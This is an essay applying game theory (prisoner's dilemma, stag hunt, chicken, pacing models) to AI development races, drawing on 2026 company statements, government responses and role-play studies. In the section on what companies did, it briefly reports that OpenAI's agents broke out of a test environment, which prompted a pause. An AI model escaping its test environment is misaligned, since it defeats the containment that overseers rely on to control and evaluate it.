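When the lag is 4, a firm that waits for proof gets only 4.1 if its rival stops, compared with 10 if both stop together. When the lag is 1, waiting is worth 6.9, and at such low confidence it is the better choice. Since both firms reason this way, neither stops. Cutting the lag to 0.5 makes stopping first worthwhile.

In this example, faster detection is harmful only when confidence is between about 7% and 12%, so the result isn't a general argument against monitoring. But it suggests that developers who deeply distrust each other may benefit from better monitoring only if the improvement is large.

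### Seeing how close a rival is

Monitoring can reveal how capable a rival is as well as whether it is holding back. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this knowledge can encourage closely matched states to cut corners on safety. In their model, two states each choose a level of safety once, so neither can respond to the other's choice. A parameter called decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

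When luck matters more than a small lead, openness is safer than secrecy, partly because neither state gains much by cutting corners. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches 6, and more dangerous beyond that.

They illustrate the effects of information with four cases:

- **Space race.** The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. It gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite within four months.
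- **Missile race.** Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, hoping the United States would give up. It believed it was far behind and built faster instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- **Non-proliferation.** Most states without nuclear weapons know they are far behind, and accept limits in return for peaceful nuclear technology.
- **South Africa.** It built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals didn't start a race in response.

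Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the model rather than to test it, and each case has other possible explanations. The missile case also shows that secrecy can be dangerous, because a state may race against a lead that doesn't exist.

Decisiveness may change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily on building one. If AI follows this pattern, revealing capabilities could be helpful while the route to superintelligence is unclear, but dangerous once the route is well understood.

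This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness, which depends on firms being able to respond when a rival speeds up. If a developer could prove it was still pacing while keeping secret exactly how advanced its models were, it might get the benefit of openness without encouraging a close rival to rush.

### Waiting until a technology is safer

A state may also show restraint by waiting to deploy a technology it has already developed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that gain knowledge at random times and choose in each period whether to wait or deploy. A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one it understands better. Waiting gives it time to learn how to avoid a disaster, but also gives its rival time to catch up or deploy first.

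Making the technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both can wait, and if they draw level they deploy only the weaker version. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version available. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore turn a cautious race into a reckless one. Large enough improvements would make the race safer again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a lower hazard makes racing more attractive.

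Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find a middle range in which each state avoids the riskier deployments only if it expects the other to do the same, as in a stag hunt. If a hostile follower is already cutting corners, catching up can reduce the overall risk, because the follower can then compete using a version it understands better. Helping a weaker follower can increase the risk by making it capable enough to gamble on an unsafe system.

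### What the models assume

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a second racer at the same level adds no risk. The models therefore leave out the main reason to yield in chicken. The danger is also easier to end in *Racing to Ruin* than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because it disappears as soon as both firms stop, even if they have already built something unsafe.

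The pacing model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how quickly it is rising. Real developers disagree about this. A company that sincerely believed it was pacing could look like a racer to a more cautious rival, which might start racing in response. The firms in the model also can't speed up safety research, although a real company could pace by moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

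The pacing model's most important omission may be a finish line, like the arrival of AGI in RAND's game. Profits in the model grow smoothly, so a firm that falls slightly behind can still respond. With a finish line, even a short detection lag could bring back the prisoner's dilemma if it let a firm cover the last stretch of the race undetected.

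## What two-by-two games leave out

A two-by-two matrix leaves out timing and additional developers, both of which can change the outcome of a race. It also treats each developer as a single decision-maker with two choices, and usually assumes that both agree about the risks. Relaxing these assumptions may only add detail, but it sometimes changes which game the developers are in.

### Games inside games

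A company's founders, staff, investors and board may want different things. A founder may gain far more from winning than an employee on a fixed salary, so the founder would be tempted to race at risks the employee would reject. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when one overtakes the other, if the winner gains what the loser loses. But a model can usually treat the company as one player with the payoffs of whoever controls it. Disagreements within the company change the result only if they change who decides, for example because staff threaten to leave.

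Divisions within a state matter more. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, no matter how many developers race. Two governments each consider a catastrophe 9 times as bad as winning is good. The companies in each country count only their own losses, so they consider a catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good. The payoffs below use the same formulas as before, with winning worth 1 and losing worth −1.

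| Players | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two governments | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
| Two companies in one country | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The same mismatch arises at any risk between 10% and 33%. If the governments let their companies set the pace of development, the companies race, even though both governments would prefer that all of them stop.

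Each government could restrain its own companies by law, but it would also need to believe that the other government could do the same. Suppose government A is 80% sure that government B wants to hold back, but gives B only a 50% chance of making its companies comply. A then puts the chance that B's companies will stop at 40%. That is below the 44% A needs at this level of risk, so A lets its own companies race. If A gave B a 60% chance of making its companies comply, the chance that they would stop would rise to 48%, and A would hold back.

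Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but they assume in their model that countries guide what their firms do. This is reasonable when governments can enforce their decisions. When they can't, trust between governments isn't enough for mutual restraint, and the two-state model gives the wrong answer.

Political parties can cause a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues note that a US governing party has to think about the next presidential election, which may lead it to act against the country's long-term interests. A party might be tempted to race when the country would do better to hold back, if it expected voters to punish it for falling behind but expected any catastrophe to come after the election.

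Companies can also influence what their government wants, which a model that takes the government's payoffs as given can't show. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. A government that came to see losing as worse would need more confidence that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. It might be tempted to race even if its rival stopped if it came to see winning as more valuable.

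### More than two choices

Developers can also slow down without stopping. Suppose each can stop, race, or pace its work so that safety research keeps up. An AI built by a racing developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one built by a pacing developer has a 5% chance. Only the winner's AI matters. A pacing developer has a 40% chance of beating a racing one, and any developer that continues beats one that stops. With a catastrophe worth −9, A's payoffs are:

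| | B stops | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| **A paces** | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.36 |
| **A races** | −1 | −1.16 | −1.8 |

If stopping and racing were the only choices, this would be a stag hunt, and the developers might both stop or both race. If they can also pace, neither outcome is an equilibrium, because each developer does best by pacing, whatever the other does. So both pace, and they do worse than if both had stopped but much better than if both had raced.

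This depends on how much pacing slows a developer down. If a pacing developer had less than about a 26% chance of beating a racing one, the best response to a racer would be to race, so both racing would again be an equilibrium, alongside both pacing. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a similar third option to their own model, in which a state puts more effort into safety while continuing development. They expect this option to be rational only in a narrow "Goldilocks zone".

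Other choices may matter less. A company can withhold a release and still race. It can also race while lobbying for a law that would make everyone stop, because in a prisoner's dilemma it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. Sharing safety research can make a rival's AI less dangerous, but a rival that thinks its AI has become safer may be more tempted to race.

Countries may also want different things from AI. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models, and China on using AI throughout its economy. A country that mainly wants to use AI has less to gain from building it first. If this difference is real, a game that gives both countries the same prize overstates how tempted China is to race.

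### When each side is playing a different game

Developers that disagree about the risk can be in different games even if they have the same values. Suppose A thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% whether one or both race, and B thinks it is 5%. A has stag hunt payoffs and B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's, each based on that developer's own estimate of the risk.

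| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, 0.5 |
| **A races** | −1, −1.4 | −1.8, −0.45 |

B races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, because it gets −1.8 by racing and −2.6 by holding back. Both developers race, as in the earlier example of two countries that disagreed about how bad acceleration would be, although both would rather hold back together.

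Raising A's estimate of the danger, even to 50%, wouldn't help. A would still race against B, because holding back wouldn't make B's AI safer. Raising B's estimate above 10% would turn the game into a stag hunt for both. A penalty for racing that lowered B's payoff by more than 0.5 but less than 0.95 would do the same. A would then hold back without a penalty if it had good reason to believe that B would too.

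A developer with stag hunt payoffs wants to do whatever its rival does, so the result depends on the rival's payoffs.

| B's payoffs | Result if A has stag hunt payoffs |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Both race |
| Stag hunt | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | No stable pair of choices |
| Harmony | Both hold back |

The chicken case is unstable because A wants to match B, while B wants to do the opposite of A. If A holds back, B races, and then A races too. B then holds back, A follows, and B is tempted to race again. Between real developers, this might look like repeated pauses that break down.

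Giving both sides the same payoffs can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. If analysts wrongly assumed that B was as worried as A, they would recommend building trust, but B would race anyway.

### Can talk of a race help to start one?

The formal games leave out their own names, which may affect what real players expect of each other. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews 11 experiments in which people played for money under different names. When Liberman and colleagues called a prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game" instead of the "Wall Street Game", cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher. A larger experiment, with 448 people, found a difference of about 19 points. Several others found no clear effect, and a few found slightly less cooperation under the friendlier name.

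In the larger experiment, the label made no difference when the players chose in turn. The researchers took this as evidence that the label had changed what players expected of each other rather than what they wanted. Someone who cares only about their own money should defect in a prisoner's dilemma whatever they expect the other player to do. The players who responded to the label were therefore probably willing to cooperate if others did, which made the game more like a stag hunt for them.

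If the same is true of AI developers, talk of a race should matter most in a stag hunt. At a 20% risk, a developer whose confidence that its rival would hold back fell from 50% to 40% would switch from holding back to racing. At a 5% risk, it would race at either level of confidence. In chicken, expecting a rival to race would make a developer more likely to yield. But governments and companies know far more about their rivals than the participants in these experiments did, so a label should affect them less.

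Cobben and colleagues found that the way a game is presented also affects language models' choices. They gave 14 models stories about high-stakes conflicts, with and without numerical payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding the numbers made the models about 11 percentage points less likely to choose what was best for the two players together. Drawing attention to a game's structure can apparently make some players more selfish, even when the stakes are the same.

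Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of a race with China may help create one. In their view, such talk can set off a security dilemma, because each side takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real. They also think the race gives companies an excuse to neglect safety.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, considers competition in military AI a security dilemma rather than an arms race. Under one standard definition, military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10% a year, but Scharre cites an estimate that AI research and development made up only about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020. He advises governments not to call the competition an arms race, because a country that thinks it is in one may skip safety tests.

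Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey aircraft to illustrate the danger of haste. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case shows that haste is dangerous but not that talk of a race causes haste.

People who believe AI development is a race can reply that avoiding the word wouldn't end the competition. Scharre agrees that military competition in AI is real and doesn't want the United States to withdraw from it. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. If that is right, the race results from the payoffs, and changing the language would achieve little.

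Arbel and Tokson also dispute the payoffs. They argue that no country can win a lasting lead, because AI knowledge spreads too quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, for example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If leads are this short, winning is worth less, so a smaller risk is enough to remove the temptation to race. AI that improves itself could make a lead last longer, though Arbel and Tokson doubt it would.

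It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China doesn't yet appear intent on a race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking one. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued against a moratorium by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba. Its chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Both claims can be true, because a company may be racing when its government isn't.

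People who describe AI development as a race may also have other aims. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), officials and AI companies use the idea to argue against regulation at home. They may still be right about China, but rivals who hear the argument may take it as a sign that the United States won't restrain its own AI development.

### Why simple models are still useful

Abraham and colleagues argue that a model with few quantities gives policymakers a common starting point and helps them separate the dangers of the technology from those that cooperation could reduce. Roussel and colleagues add that more complicated models can be harder to understand and may apply to fewer situations.

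A simple model can also show which disagreements matter. In RAND's model, a country is tempted to accelerate if the value of better odds of being first, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds c, the harm from the added risk. A is the value of being first, B is the value of being second, and x is the chance that a country that doesn't accelerate beats one that does. Suppose two advisers agree that B is 20 and x is 0.2, but one thinks A is 100 and the other thinks it is 60. They then value the better odds at 24 and 12, so their disagreement affects whether the country is tempted to accelerate only if c is between 12 and 24.

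Both advisers should conclude that the game is a stag hunt if c is 40 and a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10. Their disagreement about the prize makes no difference in either case, so they would do better to investigate the risk. If c were 18, the prize would matter, because one adviser would see a prisoner's dilemma and the other a stag hunt.

Simple games also show what a description has to include. The 604 strategic risks that Cobben and colleagues identified matched an average of three games each. The researchers then had a language model write more detailed scenarios, each designed to fit one game. Two people independently classified 30 of these scenarios from the text alone and agreed on 26. Much of the earlier ambiguity therefore probably came from missing information about payoffs, which a more complicated model would also need.

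## What developers' words and actions reveal about the game

Developers rarely publish how they rank the four outcomes, so outsiders have to infer the ranking from what developers say and do. In 2026 several AI companies said that development should slow down, and that their rivals should slow down with them.

A developer has reason to say "We would slow down if the others did" in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it gains if its rivals believe the statement and slow down. It may also sincerely want an agreement that binds everyone, even though it would break one that carried no penalty.

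### A test of the payoffs

The games can be distinguished by what a developer does when it is sure that its rivals have stopped, which reveals temptation, and when it is sure that they won't stop, which reveals fear. The last two rows of the table show these observations, and the first two show weaker evidence.

| Does the developer... | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |
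|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want a halt that binds everyone? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless it expects its rival to yield | Yes |
| race when unsure about its rivals? | Yes | Yes | If its confidence is too low | If its rival seems likely to yield | No |
| race when sure its rivals have stopped? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| race when sure its rivals will race? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Developers are usually unsure what their rivals will do, and racing while unsure rules out only harmony. Holding back is more informative because it counts against both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock, provided the developer gave something up and had no other reason to wait. Developers often do have another reason, such as a security problem, a shortage of chips or a wish to impress regulators.

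### What the companies said

On June 4 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The developers would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

By this account, Anthropic would not be tempted to race past rivals that had stopped. Yet it also called the incentive to defect quietly from a pause "enormous", because a developer that carried on could inherit the lead. Both claims can be true if Anthropic thinks that its rivals are tempted and it is not, though its rivals may think the same about Anthropic. If Anthropic is right, it has stag hunt payoffs but its rivals have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so trust alone would not produce a pause.

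According to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*, OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French company Mistral did not immediately say whether they would join. That reveals little about which game they are in, since a company in any of the three might wait for details.

On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only for government help in developing the tools to slow down, and did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause.

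People who want this option think mutual restraint could become better than a mutual race, which is evidence against a deadlock. Their support is little evidence of whether developers would be tempted to race while others held back, because tools for monitoring and enforcing a slowdown would be useful in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Employees may also want different things from their employers, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

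The heads of the companies went further on September 12. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. calling for slower development. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, agreed an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Limits on the rate of progress would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments.

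Amodei was unusually exact about the fear of falling behind. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. If the lead were six months, Amodei would accept a delay of up to six months whatever Chinese developers did, as in a harmony game, but he would accept a longer delay only if Chinese developers slowed down too. A developer can therefore be in different games depending on how much restraint is proposed.

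Altman's position was less precise. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports his view that progress should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI would refuse some risks even if its rivals accepted them, but Altman did not say which risks he considers reckless.

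In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. A company in a stag hunt would want the same assurance.

The companies' failure to agree on a common pace doesn't prove that they are tempted to race, because companies that all wanted to slow down might still hesitate to make a deal that could break competition law. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman, however, said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

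### How governments responded

President Donald Trump rejected an AI slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump sees leadership in AI as a key part of the competition with China, and that he and his allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

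On September 29 Trump promised never to stifle AI and added that "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A large lead should reduce the fear of being overtaken, because it gives the leader room to slow down. Someone who wants to keep racing despite such a lead probably expects to gain a lot from winning, or thinks the risk is small.

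Either belief could produce temptation, and a strong enough version could produce deadlock, in which the United States would refuse a mutual slowdown even if China offered one. But Trump may have had other reasons for saying this. AI investment was supporting the stock market shortly before the midterm elections, and a government that hopes for concessions from China has reason to sound unwilling to slow down.

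In an interview covered by the Chinese news report *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (凤凰网, 2026), Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that talks with China about avoiding shared risks were essential and could be productive. His statement is some evidence against a deadlock.

Kratsios also said that companies that thought their technology was unsafe could simply stop. David Sacks, a former Trump official, had already dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies being regulated) or an election-season ploy.

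Sacks's challenge tests whether the companies have fear in the game-theoretic sense (an incentive to race if their rivals race), rather than whether they are sincere. A company in a stag hunt would keep racing as long as it expected its rivals to race, however dangerous it thought AI was. A company would pass the test only if its payoffs were those of harmony or chicken.

Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on the day of his promise. Its main steps are internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord"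 on AI standards*).

None of these steps limits how fast a company can develop AI, so a company could sign whether or not it was tempted to race. The signatories included Amodei, who wanted a slowdown, as well as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who had both played down the danger.

**China.** Berkowitz found no similar call to slow down in China. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position contrasts with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is." Garekar writes that China is pursuing its own approach to governing AI. These accounts are compatible, because a government can regulate AI without asking its companies to slow down.

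Developers' words and actions don't show what Chinese companies would do if American ones stopped. Alibaba announced its plan to build superintelligence while American companies were racing too, so the plan could have come from either fear or temptation. Silence about a freeze is equally hard to interpret, because a company that is behind has less reason than the leader to propose one, even if it would be willing to slow down on other terms.

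### What the companies did

OpenAI's pause in the summer is the best-documented case of restraint. After its agents broke out of a test environment, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed a more limited form of this work fairly quickly.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller training runs continued. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

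Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI accepted the drawbacks of a delay without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. For a step of this size, its reasons to hold back evidently outweighed its fear of falling behind.

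Many of those reasons would have applied even without a wider danger from AI. A company whose models have just hacked other companies could face lawsuits and lose customers if it happened again. OpenAI had also pledged that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy, it would pause development until it had better controls. On August 7 it had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

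A more cynical explanation is that a pause gives a company an excuse for disappointing investors, although a pause in training can't explain weak sales of models already on the market. Whatever the motive, a developer may find a two-week security repair worthwhile and still race if the alternative is a halt long enough for it to lose the lead.

OpenAI's two-week pause does not show whether OpenAI was tempted to exploit restraint by its rivals, because they had not stopped. The rivals' response might have shown whether they were tempted, since they could have matched the pause or tried to exploit it. But the pause was short and partial, and OpenAI gave the details only after it ended. Even if a rival had released a model during the pause, that would not show it had taken advantage of the pause, because training a frontier model takes much longer than two weeks. OpenAI always intended to release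 Astra and has since done so.

Anthropic is delaying for longer. It has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, though no agreement requires its rivals to wait. If the delay is a sacrifice, it suggests that Anthropic has limited fear of holding back alone, at least while it has a lead. But Anthropic may have been short of chips, and it can still make progress with reinforcement learning while it delays pre-training, just as OpenAI could continue pre-training while it paused reinforcement learning.

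The US government has kept some models off the market. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This shows that the government can make US companies hold back a product, which matters if it ever wants to promise China that they will. It doesn't show what the companies would have chosen. Anthropic itself chose to withhold Claude Mythos in April, but withholding a release doesn't necessarily slow development.

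### Do leaders want to slow down because they are ahead?

Critics argue that calls for a slowdown serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and did not delay its plans to go public. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied to the essay by objecting that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting the limits (quoted in Huamani and Chan).

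Critics had made similar points about Anthropic's call in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the call came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call was "a genuine call to slow down".

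A developer in the lead can be sincere in calling for a slowdown even if it would benefit from one. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, the risk of catastrophe was 5% and mutual restraint was worth 0 to each developer. Suppose instead that a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage and so be worth 0.6 to the leader and −0.6 to the follower, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| | T | R | P | S | Payoffs like those in |
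|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Stag hunt |
| Follower | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Deadlock |

The leader is no more worried about catastrophe than before, but it would keep to the freeze because it would get 0.6 by holding back and 0.5 by racing. A leader's offer to slow down may therefore be reliable without being evidence that it thinks AI is very dangerous. The follower would refuse the freeze, because it prefers even a mutual race to a freeze.

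If this explained the calls for a slowdown, we would expect companies that are behind to object. Gomez did, but Altman agreed with Amodei, even though Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI. A trailing company may also have a selfish reason to support a slowdown, since it could use the time to catch up. Self-interest can therefore explain support from both leading and trailing companies, which makes the charge hard to test against their statements.

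The statements are harder to dismiss because they seem to have had a financial cost. AI stocks fell in the week after the September endorsements, according to Martin. Altman also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. That could be a real sacrifice, but companies also postpone share sales when they expect a poor price.

O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Even if he is right, their sincerity wouldn't show which game developers are playing, because a sincere person would want a binding slowdown as much in a prisoner's dilemma as in a stag hunt.

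### Playing out the race

Researchers can also ask people to act out an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the role-playing game "Intelligence Rising", held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

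The players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI research capacity, without knowing what the others will choose. Teams can keep some of their choices secret. They compete to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe, and an unsafe system harms everyone.

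No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every session. The company teams often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. The secret question comes close to testing whether a team would defect even if the others complied, but a team might also defect because it expected the others to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't separate these motives, so the defections fit a stag hunt with little trust as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

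Players sometimes paused before reaching the most advanced AI, and these sessions often ended better. The researchers suggest that such caution may be less realistic.

Role-play is weak evidence about real payoffs, mainly because players can enjoy winning but lose almost nothing if the dice produce a catastrophe. How much a real developer would lose in a catastrophe determines whether it would be tempted.

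The rules also encouraged a race. The designers gave each team its own victory conditions and made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. Companies would race ahead unless the government teams acted early. The researchers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, although everyone could lose together. In a truly zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so two sides could never both prefer mutual restraint. The sessions ended soon after deployment, which left little time for retaliation.

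The record also has problems. It relies on the memories of three facilitators who had helped design the game and who also wrote the paper. They had written reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. These players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, which shows how they imagined the Chinese government would behave.

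The sessions show that people who know about the dangers of AI can still race when the rules reward it. The sessions are also useful for finding weaknesses in an agreement before anyone relies on it.

### Observations that would settle the matter

The clearest evidence about a developer's temptation to race would come if all its serious rivals halted and it could verify that they had. If the developer also held back, without facing any penalty for racing, its payoffs would be those of a stag hunt or harmony. If it raced, they would be those of a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or chicken. The halt would have to cover research as well as releases, and last long enough for the developer to gain something by continuing.

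A partial version of this test would be possible if a government made one company stop training for several months. Observers could then see whether its closest rival slowed down, carried on as before or sped up. The rival would have to know about the halt while it was happening, and observers would need access to the rival's internal plans. But even a rival with stag hunt payoffs might continue if several other companies were still racing.

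The US government's response to a Chinese offer of a verified mutual slowdown would suggest how it sees the game. If it rejected every version, however good the inspections and penalties, that would suggest a deadlock. If it thought inspections were enough, it would probably see a stag hunt. If it insisted on penalties as well, it would probably think that at least one side was in a prisoner's dilemma.

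Internal documents could help too. Nicholson's railway memorandum is still useful because in it he compared several outcomes privately, when he had less reason to posture. In an equivalent document, an AI company would estimate what it would gain by racing if its rivals stopped, and what it would lose by holding back if they didn't.

Evidence about the fear of falling behind may come sooner. Anthropic has delayed the training run until at least January 2027. If its rivals are clearly still racing then and it postpones the run again, even though it has the chips and waiting would significantly hurt it, that would suggest it doesn't fear falling behind enough to race. If it starts the run because its rivals haven't slowed down, it could be in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

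## What happens when one developer stops alone

Suppose a leading developer stops its frontier work before any rival has agreed to do the same. The table shows how a single rival would respond if it knew the pause was permanent, in the earlier examples where winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9.

| Game | Risk if one races / both race | Rival's best reply | Pauser's payoff | Its payoff if both race |
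|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% / 5% | Race | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| Stag hunt | 20% / 20% | Hold back | 0 | −1.8 |
| Chicken | 5% / 20% | Race | −1.4 | −1.8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the pauser gives up its chance of winning and the risk stays at 5%. In chicken, the rival races because the pauser has yielded, though the pause still cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. In the stag hunt, unlike the other two games, the rival stops too.

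Real rivals would be less sure that the pause will last, and they also have to consider what other rivals will do. In the stag hunt, a rival follows only if the pause raises its confidence that the others will hold back above a threshold, which is 44% here. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that the pause will last but thinks there is only a 50% chance that a third company will stop. The chance that both will hold back is then 45%, just enough for the rival to stop too. If it gave the third company a 40% chance of stopping, the combined chance would be 36%, and it would race.

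The developer that stops first also takes a risk. If its rival doesn't follow, its payoff is −2.6 instead of −1.8, so a permanent pause is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 31% chance of following.

### A pause that can end

A developer that plans to restart if its rival races on can justify a pause at a lower chance of the rival following. If a failed pause cut the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, its expected payoff in the stag hunt would fall by only 0.16. A trial pause would then be worthwhile if the rival had more than about an 8% chance of following. If the failed pause cut the developer's chance of winning to 25%, that threshold would rise to about 18%.

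The option to restart can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that sees a permanent pause can race alone and get 0.5. If the pauser will restart unless the rival stops, the rival chooses between mutual restraint, worth 0, and a race worth −0.26, which it has a 60% chance of winning. It does better to stop, unless its head start would give it more than about a 74% chance of winning. The rival would still be tempted to start again in secret, so the option to restart works only if the pauser would notice quickly.

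In chicken, the pauser's threat to restart is not believable, because after a failed pause the pauser would get −1.96 by racing and −1.4 by staying out. A rival that knows this will keep racing.

### The dispute over *Against SURA*

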